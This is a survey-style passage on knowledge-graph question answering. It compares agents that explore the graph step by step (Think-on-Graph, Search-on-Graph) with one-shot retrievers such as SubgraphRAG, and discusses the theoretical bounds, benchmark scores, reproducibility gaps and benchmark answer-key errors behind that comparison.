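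Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing…*, proved what each missing round costs. With *d* rounds, the least number of reads that works in every case is

(*k* − *d*) × *m* + *d*.

The program follows the chain until its last round, when it also reads every remaining table in full. For three tables of *m* = 50 entries, it makes 3 reads in three rounds, 52 in two rounds and 101 in one. Each round removed adds *m* − 1 reads, here 49.

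To show that no better method exists, Huseynzade imagines an opponent who fills in the tables while the program reads them. The opponent writes each entry's own position into it, so reading a whole table reveals nothing about the chain. If every entry held the same number instead, the program could find where the chain leaves the table without finding where it enters, and save a read. The opponent changes the pattern only when the program reads the entry that the chain has reached, and then sends the chain to a place the program has not read. The proof covers deterministic programs, which make no random choices, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

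Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, proved a related result for programs that may use randomness and may err up to a third of the time. For every *k* up to nearly *n*, the size of the input, there is a task that takes roughly *k* look-ups when the program may adapt *k* times, but a number proportional to *n* when it may adapt one time fewer. They built the task for this purpose, and at its core it also consists of following pointers. They discuss a limit on how much adaptation can save, because one batch of *R*^*q* look-ups can replace *q* adaptive ones, where *R* is the number of possible replies to each. With three look-ups and 50 possible replies, the batch has 125,000 look-ups, the size of the third hop in the opening example. For some tasks, the saving is small or zero.

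These theorems do not carry over directly to one-shot retrieval. In one-round pointer chasing, the program must choose all its reads before it gets any results, whereas a one-shot retriever can follow edges, but without using the language model to choose each next edge. The number of reads also matters less to the retriever's total compute than the amount of text the language model must then process, because a database can go through thousands of triples with little compute.

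*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long search with many short ones. In its setting, a program can query a node to get all its neighbors, and must decide which of two candidates is connected to the starting node. If the graph consists of two separate paths of *L* edges each, a program can always answer correctly with *L* − 1 queries, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer it can do no better than a coin toss.

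A harder graph has *d* junctions in a row, each offering a short route and a route twice as long, with nothing to tell them apart. The program may only query nodes that it has already seen in an earlier result, a rule that the interfaces in *Wikidata Search Traces* also enforce. With 100 junctions, a search with a budget of 1.2 times the shortest route is right at most 55% of the time, while one with a budget of 2.4 times is right at least 86% of the time. Voting among short searches can make up the difference, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. With three or four junctions, the formula puts no limit on the short searches, so the theorem doesn't apply to typical benchmark questions. Mirtaheri and colleagues also intended the theorem for a different use, in which a model reasons at length about a graph already in its prompt.

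### When the model knows part of the graph

A language model that explores Freebase is not a blank program, because it learned many of the same facts in training. Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, included this in a mathematical model, which they presented at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. There is a true graph with *n* entities, and the language model knows some of its edges. A question names two entities and asks for a path between them. Four definitions describe what the model can do:

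- A *retrieval oracle* is a function that takes an entity and returns one of its true edges, chosen at random with equal chances. If the entity has no edges, the function returns a blank.
- A *grounded algorithm* may only answer with edges that it got from the oracle or already knew.
- A pair of graphs, the true one and the known one, is *q-retrieval friendly* for an algorithm if the algorithm needs at most *q* oracle calls on average. It must return a correct path, or reply "no" if there is none.
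- The pair is *γ-admissible* if the known edges join some of the entities into one cluster, and every entity that has neighbors has at least a share γ of its true neighbors in that cluster.

The theoretical model assumes that the question names both ends of the path, so it suits some questions better than others. Blum and colleagues give the example of a cuisine that both Alice and Bob like. The CWQ question about films with Taylor Lautner and costumes by Nina Proctor has the same form, since each such film lies on a path between two named people. The question about the river that starts at Shannon Pot names only one end, and the other end is the answer. The theorems don't cover multi-hop questions of that kind, although those questions most need step-by-step search.

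### One missing fact

In the first theorem, the true graph consists of two stars, each with a central entity connected to many others, called leaves. One more edge joins a random leaf of one star to a random leaf of the other. The language model's knowledge includes both stars but not this edge. Any method of getting from one star to the other has to find the edge, which takes a number of calls proportional to *n*.

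This is because a call reveals the joining edge only if the algorithm queries one of its two ends. Suppose the graph has 1,002 entities, so each star has 500 leaves. Even if the oracle never returns an edge already stored in the model, 250 calls on the leaves of one star find the joining edge only half the time. Splitting the calls evenly between the stars lowers the chance to 44%, because calls on both sides can find the same edge.

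So a model can know nearly every edge and still need hundreds of calls to find the last one. But this result depends on the leaves being indistinguishable. If the missing fact is that a particular author moved to a particular city, the model can usually guess from the question or the relation's name which entity to ask about.

### No knowledge, or scattered knowledge

In the second theorem, the language model knows no edges, and every entity in the true graph is directly connected to every other. A single edge therefore joins the two named entities. But the oracle returns a random edge, so an algorithm that needs that particular edge must make about as many calls as there are entities.

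Looking for a neighbor that both ends share is quicker. This is the birthday paradox: in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. In a graph of a million entities, 707 random neighbors of one end and 707 of the other have about 707 × 707 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 entities in common on average. Finding a path of two edges with a probability of one half therefore takes at least about 1,400 calls. The same limit applies to longer paths, because the search still has to reach an entity it has already found, so any method needs on the order of √*n* calls in a graph of *n* entities.

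A function that returned all of an entity's neighbors would find the path in a single call. Blum and colleagues therefore also study a stronger oracle on sparser graphs. In a random graph, each possible edge exists with probability *p*, and the language model knows so few edges that it has less than one per entity on average. Its knowledge then consists of many small clusters. One call returns every true edge that leads out of the cluster containing the chosen entity. Even so, an algorithm must either make a number of calls of order

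1 / (*p* × log² *n* × √*n*)

or succeed with a probability of at most *p* × log² *n* plus a term that vanishes in large graphs. At the lowest density the theorem allows, *p* = 1.5 log *n* / *n*, the bound becomes √*n* / (1.5 log³ *n*).

The paper's summary simplifies this to order √*n*, leaving out logarithms that make a large difference at realistic sizes. For Freebase's 45 million entities, √*n* is about 6,700, while the full formula gives 0.8 if the unspecified constant is 1. The theorem describes how the number of calls grows with the graph, but a developer can't use it to predict how many calls to expect. The bound also gets weaker as the graph gets denser, because each call then returns more edges.

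For random graphs somewhat denser than this minimum, Blum and colleagues nearly reach the order √*n*. They adapt a method from *Sublinear Time Shortest Path in Expander Graphs* (Alon, Grønlund and colleagues, 2023), which was developed for expanders, graphs without bottlenecks. The method searches outwards from both ends until the two searches meet. Suppose that every entity has 50 edges and the ends are four hops apart. A search from one end may have to visit 50⁴ = 6.25 million entities, while two searches of two hops visit about 5,000 in total. This saving also depends on knowing both ends.

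### Enough knowledge to cross the graph

The number of calls falls sharply once the known edges join up. In a random graph, this happens when the average entity has more than one known edge. A single cluster, called the giant component, then contains a fixed share γ of all entities, where γ is the solution of

γ = 1 − e^(−*c*γ)

and *c* is the average number of known edges per entity. Solving this for a few values shows how sudden the change is:

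| Known edges per entity, on average | Share of entities in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | close to 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

With such a cluster, the algorithm doesn't have to discover the whole path. It only has to get from each end into the cluster, and it can cross the rest from memory. Blum and colleagues' bidirectional algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Ask the oracle for an edge of the first entity.
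2. Ask the oracle for an edge of the second entity.
3. Add both edges to the known graph.
4. Look for a path between the two entities in the enlarged graph, and stop if there is one.

In an invented example, a model is asked how a little-known painter and a local politician are connected. It knows neither of them but knows a lot about cities and universities. Its first call for the painter returns a village that it can't link to anything, and its second returns the University of Vienna. The politician's first edge leads to Vienna. The model already knows that the university is in Vienna, so it has a path after two rounds, having retrieved only the two ends.

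If at least a share γ of each entity's neighbors are in the cluster, each call reaches the cluster with probability at least γ. Each end therefore needs at most 1/γ calls on average, and the two ends together need at most 2/γ. With γ = 0.25, the bound is four calls per end and eight in total, regardless of the graph's size.

The algorithm as written can make more than eight oracle calls on average because it calls the oracle for both ends in every round, even after one of them has reached the cluster. With γ = 0.25, it takes 5.7 rounds on average for both ends to reach the cluster, or about 11 calls. The limit of eight holds if the algorithm stops asking about an end once it is connected, which is an easy change. The number of calls is constant in either case.

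The theorem for random graphs applies to fewer cases than the table suggests. Its proof requires the average number of known edges to exceed a constant that is at least 450. This is probably much higher than necessary, but the theorem leaves open the cases between the scattered knowledge of the previous section and knowledge this dense. Real knowledge graphs also aren't random. A model may know hundreds of facts about France and none about a village there, and the village's few edges may all lead to other villages the model doesn't know. One such entity is enough to make the pair of graphs inadmissible, although questions about France would still be easy.

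### Guessing a path and checking it

The results so far assume that everything the model knows is true. If some types of known edges may be wrong, Blum and colleagues look for *K* separate routes across the cluster, each using a different type of edge. One trustworthy type is then enough for a correct path. If each type forms a cluster with the share γ, finding all the routes takes on the order of log *K* / γ calls, which grows slowly with *K*.

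A more general approach is to let the model propose a whole path and have a program check each edge against the true graph. If each proposed edge is correct with probability *r*, a path of *c* hops is correct with probability *r^c*. The model then needs about 1/*r^c* attempts, and each takes up to *c* checks, which gives *c*/*r^c* checks in all:

| Chance that a proposed edge is right | Checks for two hops | Checks for three hops | Checks for four hops |
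|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 8 | 24 | 64 |
| 20% | 50 | 375 | 2,500 |

The 73% from the opening example is *r^c* for *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 3. Checks turn the other 27% from wrong answers into extra attempts. This works well when the model is accurate on the subject, but quickly becomes impractical when it isn't. The estimate also assumes that each proposal is an independent guess, but a model that assigns high probability to a false fact may propose it every time.

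### Names, wording and distance

The strictest assumption in Blum and colleagues' model is that each call returns a random neighbor. An agent on a real graph sees the names of the relations and can ignore most of them. To find Australia's prime minister, it can choose the relevant relation instead of drawing random edges of Australia until one leads to Anthony Albanese.

*The evolution of navigable small-world networks* describes an older result on guided search by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, who studied grids with added long-distance links. The search uses only the positions of the current point's neighbors and of the target. If the chance of a link falls with the square of its length, always moving to the neighbor closest to the target takes on the order of log² *n* steps in a grid of *n* points. When the grid grows from one million to 100 million points, log² *n* grows by a factor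 of 1.8, while √*n* grows tenfold. For any other exponent, no method that uses only this local information can keep the number of steps that low. Knowing where the target is therefore helps only if the links are laid out suitably, and no one has shown that relation names provide anything like a distance to the answer.

Many retrievers use similarity search instead, which ranks texts by how close their numerical representations are to that of the question. In *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) found that for questions that need two passages of text, the benefit of a second search step depends mainly on whether the question names the subject of the second passage. Comparison questions name it, so searching with the question alone worked much better than searching with the first passage. For questions like "What nationality is the director of Film X?", searching with the first passage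 worked better because it contains the director's name.

Bacellar then trained a small program to decide when to add the linking sentence from the first passage to the search. The share of questions with the right second passage among the top five results rose from 84.2% to 89.8% on one question set and from 64.4% to 69.6% on another. On HotpotQA, it rose from 85.6% to 86.7%, a gain that may be due to chance. These figures cover only questions for which the first search succeeded, so they leave out the errors that add up over a walk. Bacellar calls the findings theorems, but they rest largely on measurements. They agree with the probabilities Samadi and Rafiei gave for bridge and comparison questions.

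Mistakes in the graph also limit how far any search can go. *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, 2019) models a hidden graph of meanings and a noisy copy of it in words, where one concept may have several names and some connections are missing or false. If the number of hops a question needs grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, no system that sees only the copy is likely to answer correctly, whether it retrieves once or explores step by step. Curated graphs such as Freebase have less of this noise than text does, and benchmark questions rarely need more than three or four hops.

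None of these theorems compares exploration with one-shot retrieval for the same language model on the same graph. Such a comparison would have to count the text the model reads and its mistakes in choosing edges and reading long lists, which vary from model to model. Blum and colleagues' predictions have not yet been tested on real language models. The researchers suggest comparing general models with specialized ones, for example in medicine, to see whether accuracy jumps once a model knows enough of the subject.

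## Benchmark scores with and without exploration

Researchers have mostly used scores on the WebQSP and CWQ benchmarks to argue about whether exploration beats one-shot retrieval. Think-on-Graph established this practice in 2023, and developers of new agents still compare their results with its scores.

### What Think-on-Graph gained over no graph

Sun and colleagues tested each model twice, once answering from memory with step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) and once exploring Freebase. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and each range covers the full method and the relation-only variant, ToG-R.

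| Model | CWQ, from memory | CWQ, exploring | WebQSP, from memory | WebQSP, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 39.1 | 53.6–57.6 | 57.4 | 63.7–68.9 |
| ChatGPT | 38.8 | 57.1–58.9 | 62.2 | 75.8–76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 67.6–69.5 | 67.3 | 81.9–82.6 |

Two tables in the Think-on-Graph paper give opposite CWQ scores for the method's two variants. In one, the full method scores 57.1% with ChatGPT and 67.6% with GPT-4, and ToG-R scores 58.9% and 69.5%. In the other, the two variants' scores are swapped. Later papers have copied both versions. *Simple Is Effective* lists Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 at 67.6%, and Sun, Yu and colleagues list it at 69.5%.

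Some of the gains are smaller than they look. When Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT each CWQ question several times and took the most common answer, its score without the graph rose from 38.8% to 45.4%. Against that higher score, exploration adds 12 to 14 points instead of 18 to 20. Sun and colleagues also report an improvement of 51.8 points on GrailQA, but this compares GPT-4 with the graph (81.4%) to ChatGPT without it (29.6%). For ChatGPT with and without the graph, the gain is 39.1 points.

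These gains are still large, and they show that access to the graph helped. They don't show how much of the gain a single retrieval would have produced, because Sun and colleagues did not test the same models with a one-shot retriever.

### SubgraphRAG, with one retrieval and one call

*Simple Is Effective* (2024) supplied a strong one-shot rival. Its system, SubgraphRAG, works in five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, a text encoder turns the name of every entity and relation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
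2. The encoder does the same for the question.
3. The program marks the topic entities with 1 and all others with 0, then passes the marks along the edges for a few rounds. In each round, an entity takes the average mark of the entities that point to it. The program repeats this against the direction of the edges. The results indicate how far each entity is from the topic entities, and in which direction.
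4. For each triple, a small neural network reads the numbers for the question, subject, relation and object, together with the distance marks. It returns the probability that the triple is relevant.
5. The program gives the 100 best triples to the language model, which explains its reasoning and answers in a single call.

In the Canberra question, the mark reaches Australia in the first round and Albanese in the second. The network can therefore use the fact that (Australia, prime minister, Albanese) lies one hop beyond a neighbor of Canberra, although the question names neither Australia nor Albanese. It scores each triple separately, so it can process them all at once, but it can't use what it finds in one triple to score another.

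The training questions don't come with the right triples, so the developers trained the network using the shortest paths between topic entities and answers as a substitute. Retrieval for WebQSP took 6 seconds on one graphics card, not counting database queries, while RoG, which uses a fine-tuned language model to predict chains of relations, took 948 seconds.

The table compares SubgraphRAG with the published scores of Think-on-Graph:

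| System | Model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | ChatGPT | 76.2 | 57.1–58.9 |
| SubgraphRAG, 100 triples | ChatGPT | 83.1 | 56.3 |
| SubgraphRAG, 100 triples | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 86.6 | 57.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 82.6 | 67.6–69.5 |
| SubgraphRAG, 100 triples | GPT-4o | 89.8 | 66.7 |
| SubgraphRAG, 200 triples | GPT-4o | 90.9 | 67.5 |

When both methods used ChatGPT, one-shot retrieval scored 7 points higher than exploration on WebQSP and 1 to 3 points lower on CWQ. This is consistent with CWQ having more questions that require look-ups in a particular order. *Simple Is Effective* reports that its system came second to Think-on-Graph on CWQ. The gap is 0.1 points if Think-on-Graph's correct score is 67.6%, and 2 points if it is 69.5%.

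*Simple Is Effective* also scores how well answers are grounded in the retrieved facts, on a scale from 0 to 100 where a wrong answer lowers the score more than a missing one. On questions whose answers are in the graph, SubgraphRAG with GPT-4o and 200 triples scored 82.5 on WebQSP and 66.5 on CWQ. With Llama 3.1 (70B) and 100 triples, it scored slightly higher, at 85.6 and 67.6. RoG, which is built on a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, scored 72.8 and 54.5 when trained on each benchmark separately.

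The scale is lenient towards systems that rarely answer. When Llama 3.1 (8B) read the facts from one weak retriever, it answered only 11.4% of the WebQSP questions correctly but scored 63.5. The comparison also includes no exploring agent, so it doesn't show whether exploration leads to better-grounded answers.

### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Newer agents score higher, especially on CWQ. The table groups results by model. Within each group, the same team ran all the systems, except that Sun, Yu and colleagues copied the SubgraphRAG result from its own paper.

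| System | Model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, step-by-step prompting | GPT-4o | 69.0 | 52.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4o | 80.2 | 48.9 |
| SubgraphRAG (one-shot) | GPT-4o | 90.9 | 67.5 |
| Search-on-Graph | GPT-4o | 91.3 | 75.1 |
| No graph, step-by-step prompting | GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2 | 39.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1 | 47.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | GPT-4.1-mini | 77.4 | 48.8 |
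| Chain-of-Relations | GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 60.3 |
| Think-on-Graph | GLM-5.3-Flash | 71.8 | 54.7 |
| Search-on-Graph | GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.4 | 79.4 |
| Agent with a decision model | GLM-5.3-Flash | 89.7 | 81.6 |

Search-on-Graph provides the best published evidence for exploration over one-shot retrieval. With GPT-4o as the reader for both, it scores 7.6 points higher than SubgraphRAG on CWQ and 0.4 points higher on WebQSP, where the difference is about seven of 1,639 questions. On CWQ, Search-on-Graph used an average of 5.2 GPT-4o calls and about 55,000 input tokens per question.

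Search-on-Graph, using GPT-4o to explore Wikidata, answered 79.4% of QALD-9 questions correctly. Sun, Yu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 12.7 points over the best previous result, 66.7%, which came from GPT-4o answering without a graph. The two earlier agents in the comparison also explored Wikidata with GPT-4o, but scored about 58% to 59%, lower than GPT-4o alone.

The agent in *Chain-of-Relations* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) picks a chain of relations, retrieves every entity that the chain reaches, and only then has the model remove those that don't fit the question. This is meant to keep entities that beam search would drop too early. For example, when a question goes through the winners of the Oscar for Best Actor, a beam of three keeps 3 of 97 and loses everything connected to the other 94. The agent beat Think-on-Graph on CWQ by 13 points with GPT-4.1-mini and by 12 with DeepSeek-V3.1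 (57.9% against 45.8%).

Liu and colleagues also measured how often a system answered from a path in the graph rather than from memory. With GPT-4.1-mini on CWQ, Think-on-Graph did so for 30.3% of questions and Chain-of-Relations for 77.0%. Think-on-Graph answered 47.3% of questions correctly, so more than a third of its correct answers (at least 17% of all questions) did not come from the graph.

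*Delegate or Pay* (November 2026) tests a new agent that scored 81.6% on CWQ, the highest among the training-free agents it compares. GLM-5.3-Flash plans the search, while a cheaper model reads the lists of relations and facts and can only choose among given options. The agent's 2.2-point lead over Search-on-Graph on CWQ is statistically significant, but the difference between them on WebQSP could be due to chance. Its main benefit is lower cost. At list prices, and with a similar paid decision model, 1,000 WebQSP questions cost $1.85, against $3.99 for Search-on-Graph. The three agents used the same model, graph and questions, which makes this a careful comparison of ways to explore. The comparison does not include a one-shot retriever.

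### A score that other teams could not reproduce

Think-on-Graph's published scores on CWQ are higher than those later teams got when they ran it themselves. Sun and colleagues reported at least 57.1% with ChatGPT and 67.6% with GPT-4. Reruns gave 48.9% with GPT-4o, 47.3% with GPT-4.1-mini, 45.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 54.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. All four reruns scored below the published ChatGPT result, even though they used models newer than the ChatGPT of 2023. *Simple Is Effective* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result with the published code.

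Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is better than GPT-4o at complex reasoning. Another agent, FiDeLiS, scores lower with GPT-4o (65.3%) than with GPT-4-Turbo (71.5%), so the model may explain some of the difference. But without a graph, GPT-4o scored 52.4% on CWQ, against 46.0% for GPT-4 in the 2023 test. It would be odd for the model that does better from memory to do about 20 points worse once it explores. Differences in the copy of Freebase, the prompts or the answer matching are more likely causes, but no one has published a test that separates them.

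Plan-on-Graph has the same problem. Its developers reported 75.0% on CWQ with GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues got 48.8% with GPT-4.1-mini.

In 2024, one-shot retrieval lost narrowly on CWQ to a score that nobody else has matched. A new agent's large lead over a rerun of Think-on-Graph may be due more to a weak rerun than to a better agent.

### Different readers, training and starting points

The language model that reads the facts can affect the score more than the method does. Search-on-Graph scored 56.1% on CWQ with Qwen3-4B and 77.1% with Qwen3-235B, with nothing else changed. Yet Sun, Yu and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, put systems that use GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o in the same table.

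Authors also copy results from earlier papers without running the systems again, so a comparison can depend on which figure they copy. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) reports 73.5% on CWQ for its retriever and 54.3% for an agent called Generate-on-Graph. Sun, Yu and colleagues list Generate-on-Graph at 75.2% with GPT-4, which would put the retriever 1.7 points behind the agent instead of 19 points ahead.

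Some systems also benefit from training. SubgraphRAG doesn't fine-tune its language models, but it trains a small network on each benchmark's training questions. Think-on-Graph and Search-on-Graph don't train on these questions. When SubgraphRAG's network was trained only on WebQSP and tested on CWQ, the score with GPT-4o and 100 triples fell from 66.7% to 54.9%. Using 500 triples raised it to 63.0%. A company with its own graph and no training questions would probably score closer to these lower figures.

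*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that its training-free agent scored slightly below the best trained retrievers on WebQSP but above them on CWQ. Agents whose developers train the language model score higher still, up to 88.7% on CWQ with an 8B model.

Most of these systems also receive the correct topic entities from the benchmark. DecAF and ChatKBQA, two trained systems in *Delegate or Pay*'s comparison, find the entities themselves, so they can fail at that step too. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between an agent and a one-shot retriever that both start from the given entities.

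### Smaller graphs and looser scoring

Many tests search only a small part of Freebase. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes the standard procedure as giving each question its own small graph, extracted around the topic entities. SubgraphRAG also uses such graphs. The 100 triples it selects are on average 2.3% of the candidates, so a typical graph has a few thousand triples, compared with 3 billion facts in Freebase.

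Cutting a graph down to a subgraph makes the search easier by removing most of the wrong turns, but it can also remove the answer, so that no retriever can find it. *Search-on-Graph-R1* argues that scores from ready-made subgraphs and from live search cannot be compared directly, because a separate program has already selected which facts are available in a ready-made subgraph.

With GPT-4o and 200 triples, SubgraphRAG answered 67.5% of all CWQ questions and 75.1% of those whose answers were in its graph. Search-on-Graph, also with GPT-4o, scored 75.1% on all the questions. Answers missing from SubgraphRAG's graph could therefore account for all of Search-on-Graph's 7.6-point lead. They may account for less, because Search-on-Graph might also do better on the questions whose answers are in that graph.

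Scores reported under the same name can also come from different measures. *Simple Is Effective* points out that the Hits@1 scores reported for the systems it compares with actually use the more lenient Hits. Liu and colleagues define their "Hits@1" in this way too. On the WebQSP questions whose answers were in the graph, SubgraphRAG with GPT-4o and 200 triples scored 92.4% by Hits and 87.8% by Hits@1. On CWQ, the figures were 75.1% and 69.4%. These gaps of 5 or 6 points come from the measure alone and are larger than many of the differences between systems.

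Papers also differ in what they count as a correct answer. Liu and colleagues accept only an exact match with the entity's listed name, while *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* also accepts its aliases. This may partly explain why the scores in *Chain-of-Relations* are low for every system, including the models without a graph.

Finally, because CWQ was built from WebQSP, more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in CWQ's training set. RoG was trained on both benchmarks. When *Simple Is Effective* retrained it on each one separately, RoG's WebQSP score fell from 86.7% to 82.2%. More than 60% of CWQ's test questions also have an answer that appears in CWQ's own training set, which helps any system trained on that set.

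### How many of the benchmark answers are correct

All these scores depend on the answer key being right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked this by hand for 16 sets of questions. They randomly sampled more than 1,000 test questions, with 100 from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the other sets. Two annotators who knew the field independently checked whether each question was clear, whether its listed answer was factually correct and whether its SPARQL query, if it had one, matched the question. They resolved disagreements by discussion.

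| Benchmark | Questions checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 60 | 98.7% |
| KQA Pro | 60 | 66.7% |
| QALD-9 | 60 | 61.7% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | 60 | 38.3% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% |

Zhang and colleagues give an average of 57% across all the sets. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* summarizes the result for WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA as between 30% and 60%. The samples are small, so the margins of error are about ±10 points for WebQSP, ±6 for CWQ and ±12 for GrailQA. MetaQA is also 25% in the text but 20% in the table, and 98.7% is not a possible result for 60 questions. Neither reporting error affects the finding that about half of the WebQSP and CWQ questions have a serious fault.

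Some benchmark answers are wrong. One gives 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, but that is the year he first played there. Others are out of date. WebQSP's answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Some questions are too vague to have one answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living. A question about "the book" by Charles Darwin has 153 listed answers, including duplicates. The high rate for FreebaseQA reflects easy questions, and GPT-4o answered 90.4% of them correctly without a graph.

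Search-on-Graph scores 91.3% on WebQSP, although only 52% of the benchmark's sampled answers were judged correct. If the sample is representative, Search-on-Graph matched an answer that the annotators would reject on at least 39% of the questions. This can happen when the benchmark's answers are outdated. A system that reads Freebase finds Humala and gets a point, while a model that correctly names the current president from memory gets none. Such questions exaggerate the benefit of using the graph. They shouldn't favor exploration over one-shot retrieval, since both read the same outdated facts, but they make a lead of one or two points on WebQSP close to meaningless.

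Zhang and colleagues then wrote 10,787 new questions from a 2025 copy of Wikidata, using GPT-4.1 to draft them and SPARQL queries to check the answers. In a check of 300, 96.3% were correct. They tested several systems with GPT-4o on 1,079 of the questions, and a second model judged whether a differently worded answer meant the same thing:

| What GPT-4o had to work with | Hits@1 |
|---|---|
| No graph | 57.5% |
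| Paths written by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model (GCR) | 62.8% |
| Think-on-Graph | 63.0% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0% |
| The exact facts needed | 92.2% |

The two exploring agents gained about 6 points compared with using no graph, far less than the published gains on CWQ. They also did no better than GCR, within the margin of error. In GCR, a fine-tuned model writes out paths that exist in the graph, and GPT-4o then answers. GPT-4o would have scored nearly 30 points higher with the right facts, so finding the facts was the main difficulty for all three systems.

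*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* reports that 9.4% of these test questions contain their answer word for word. The questions also don't always mention the starting entity supplied with them, and that entity often gives the answer away. This could help or mislead an agent that starts its search there, so the small gap between the agents and GCR is weak evidence that exploration adds nothing.

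## Experiments that fix the graph and the reader

*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* comes closest to a fair test of exploration. It compares two exploring agents with four trained retrievers on its own question set, GTSQA, using the same reader for all six. The reader answered 78% of the questions correctly with SubgraphRAG, the one-shot retriever that scores every triple near the topic entities, and 53% with Think-on-Graph, the better of the two agents.

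### Questions built from known facts

CWQ and similar question sets list answers but not the triples that support them, which makes it hard to judge a retriever separately from its reader. Cattaneo and colleagues started from the triples and had a language model write a question around them:

1. A program picked a random entity in an extract of Wikidata and collected a small, connected group of triples around it.
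2. GPT-4.1 read the triples and wrote a question that takes a set number of them to answer, at most six. It also listed the answer, the topic entities, the triples it had used and a matching SPARQL query.
3. The program ran the query. It discarded the question if the results didn't contain the answer, or if the query didn't use all the listed triples and topic entities.
4. Another language model reworded the question to make it sound more natural.

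In an example from the prompt, one triple gives Figueira da Foz as the place where Francisco José Fernandes Costa died, and another places that town in Portugal. The resulting question is which country he died in. Between 10% and 25% of the candidate questions passed the checks, leaving 30,477 for training and 1,622 for testing. A question's gold subgraph is the set of triples needed to answer it.

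The test questions are harder than those in WebQSP, where none requires more than two hops. About two thirds of the test questions name at least two topic entities, and 31% require three or more hops. Answering a test question also requires every topic entity it names, which is not true of some training questions. One training question asks which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play, but Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so a system can ignore Geffen and still answer correctly.

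Cattaneo and colleagues also made most test questions unlike the training questions. In 47% of test questions, the gold subgraph has a shape (an arrangement of topic entities, bridge entities and answer) that never occurs in training. In 37%, it contains a relation that never occurs in training. Only 300 test questions, fewer than a fifth, have a shape and relations that all occur in training.

As a final check on GTSQA's test questions, the researchers put the gold subgraph in GPT-4o-mini's prompt and kept only the questions it answered correctly twice in a row. This removed only 8 of 1,630 candidates. Even this small model from 2024 could therefore answer nearly every question if a retriever returned exactly the right triples, so a low score on GTSQA points to poor retrieval.

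### One reader for six retrievers

GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers for all six systems. It also did the exploring for the two agents.

| System | Triples returned | Triple recall | Correct answers (Hits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini without a graph | – | – | 31.4% |
| Plan-on-Graph (agent) | 3.7 | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| SR (trained) | 72.9 | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| Think-on-Graph (agent) | 8.0 | 32.8% | 53.0% |
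| GCR (trained) | 6.5 | 40.7% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning on Graphs (trained) | 72.2 | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| SubgraphRAG (trained) | 199.6 | 79.1% | 78.2% |

Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) uses a version of Llama 2 (7B) trained to predict chains of relations. For each question, the model writes five likely chains, such as "country, then anthem, then lyricist". A program follows these chains from the topic entities and returns every triple it meets. The model makes all its choices before it receives any part of the graph, so this is one-shot retrieval even though the chains can have several hops. SR does much the same with a smaller model. GCR restricts its model to paths that exist in the graph, but Cattaneo and colleagues had to limit it to two hops because longer paths took too long to index.

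The systems ranked in the same order whether answers had to match the correct names strictly or GPT-5-mini judged whether they meant the same thing. With GPT-5-mini as judge, Think-on-Graph scored 55.1% and SubgraphRAG 79.5%.

Part of Think-on-Graph's score comes from the reader's memory. The system answered 53% of the questions correctly, but the retrieved triples contained the correct answer for only 36%. The reader therefore answered at least 17% of the questions correctly when the triples did not contain the answer.

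### Where the agents lost facts

Triple recall, the share of gold triples that a system finds, explains most of the differences in the table. When Cattaneo and colleagues grouped the questions by shape, triple recall had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of correct answers. The presence of the answer itself among the retrieved triples was a weaker predictor, because the reader also needs the facts that show why that answer is correct.

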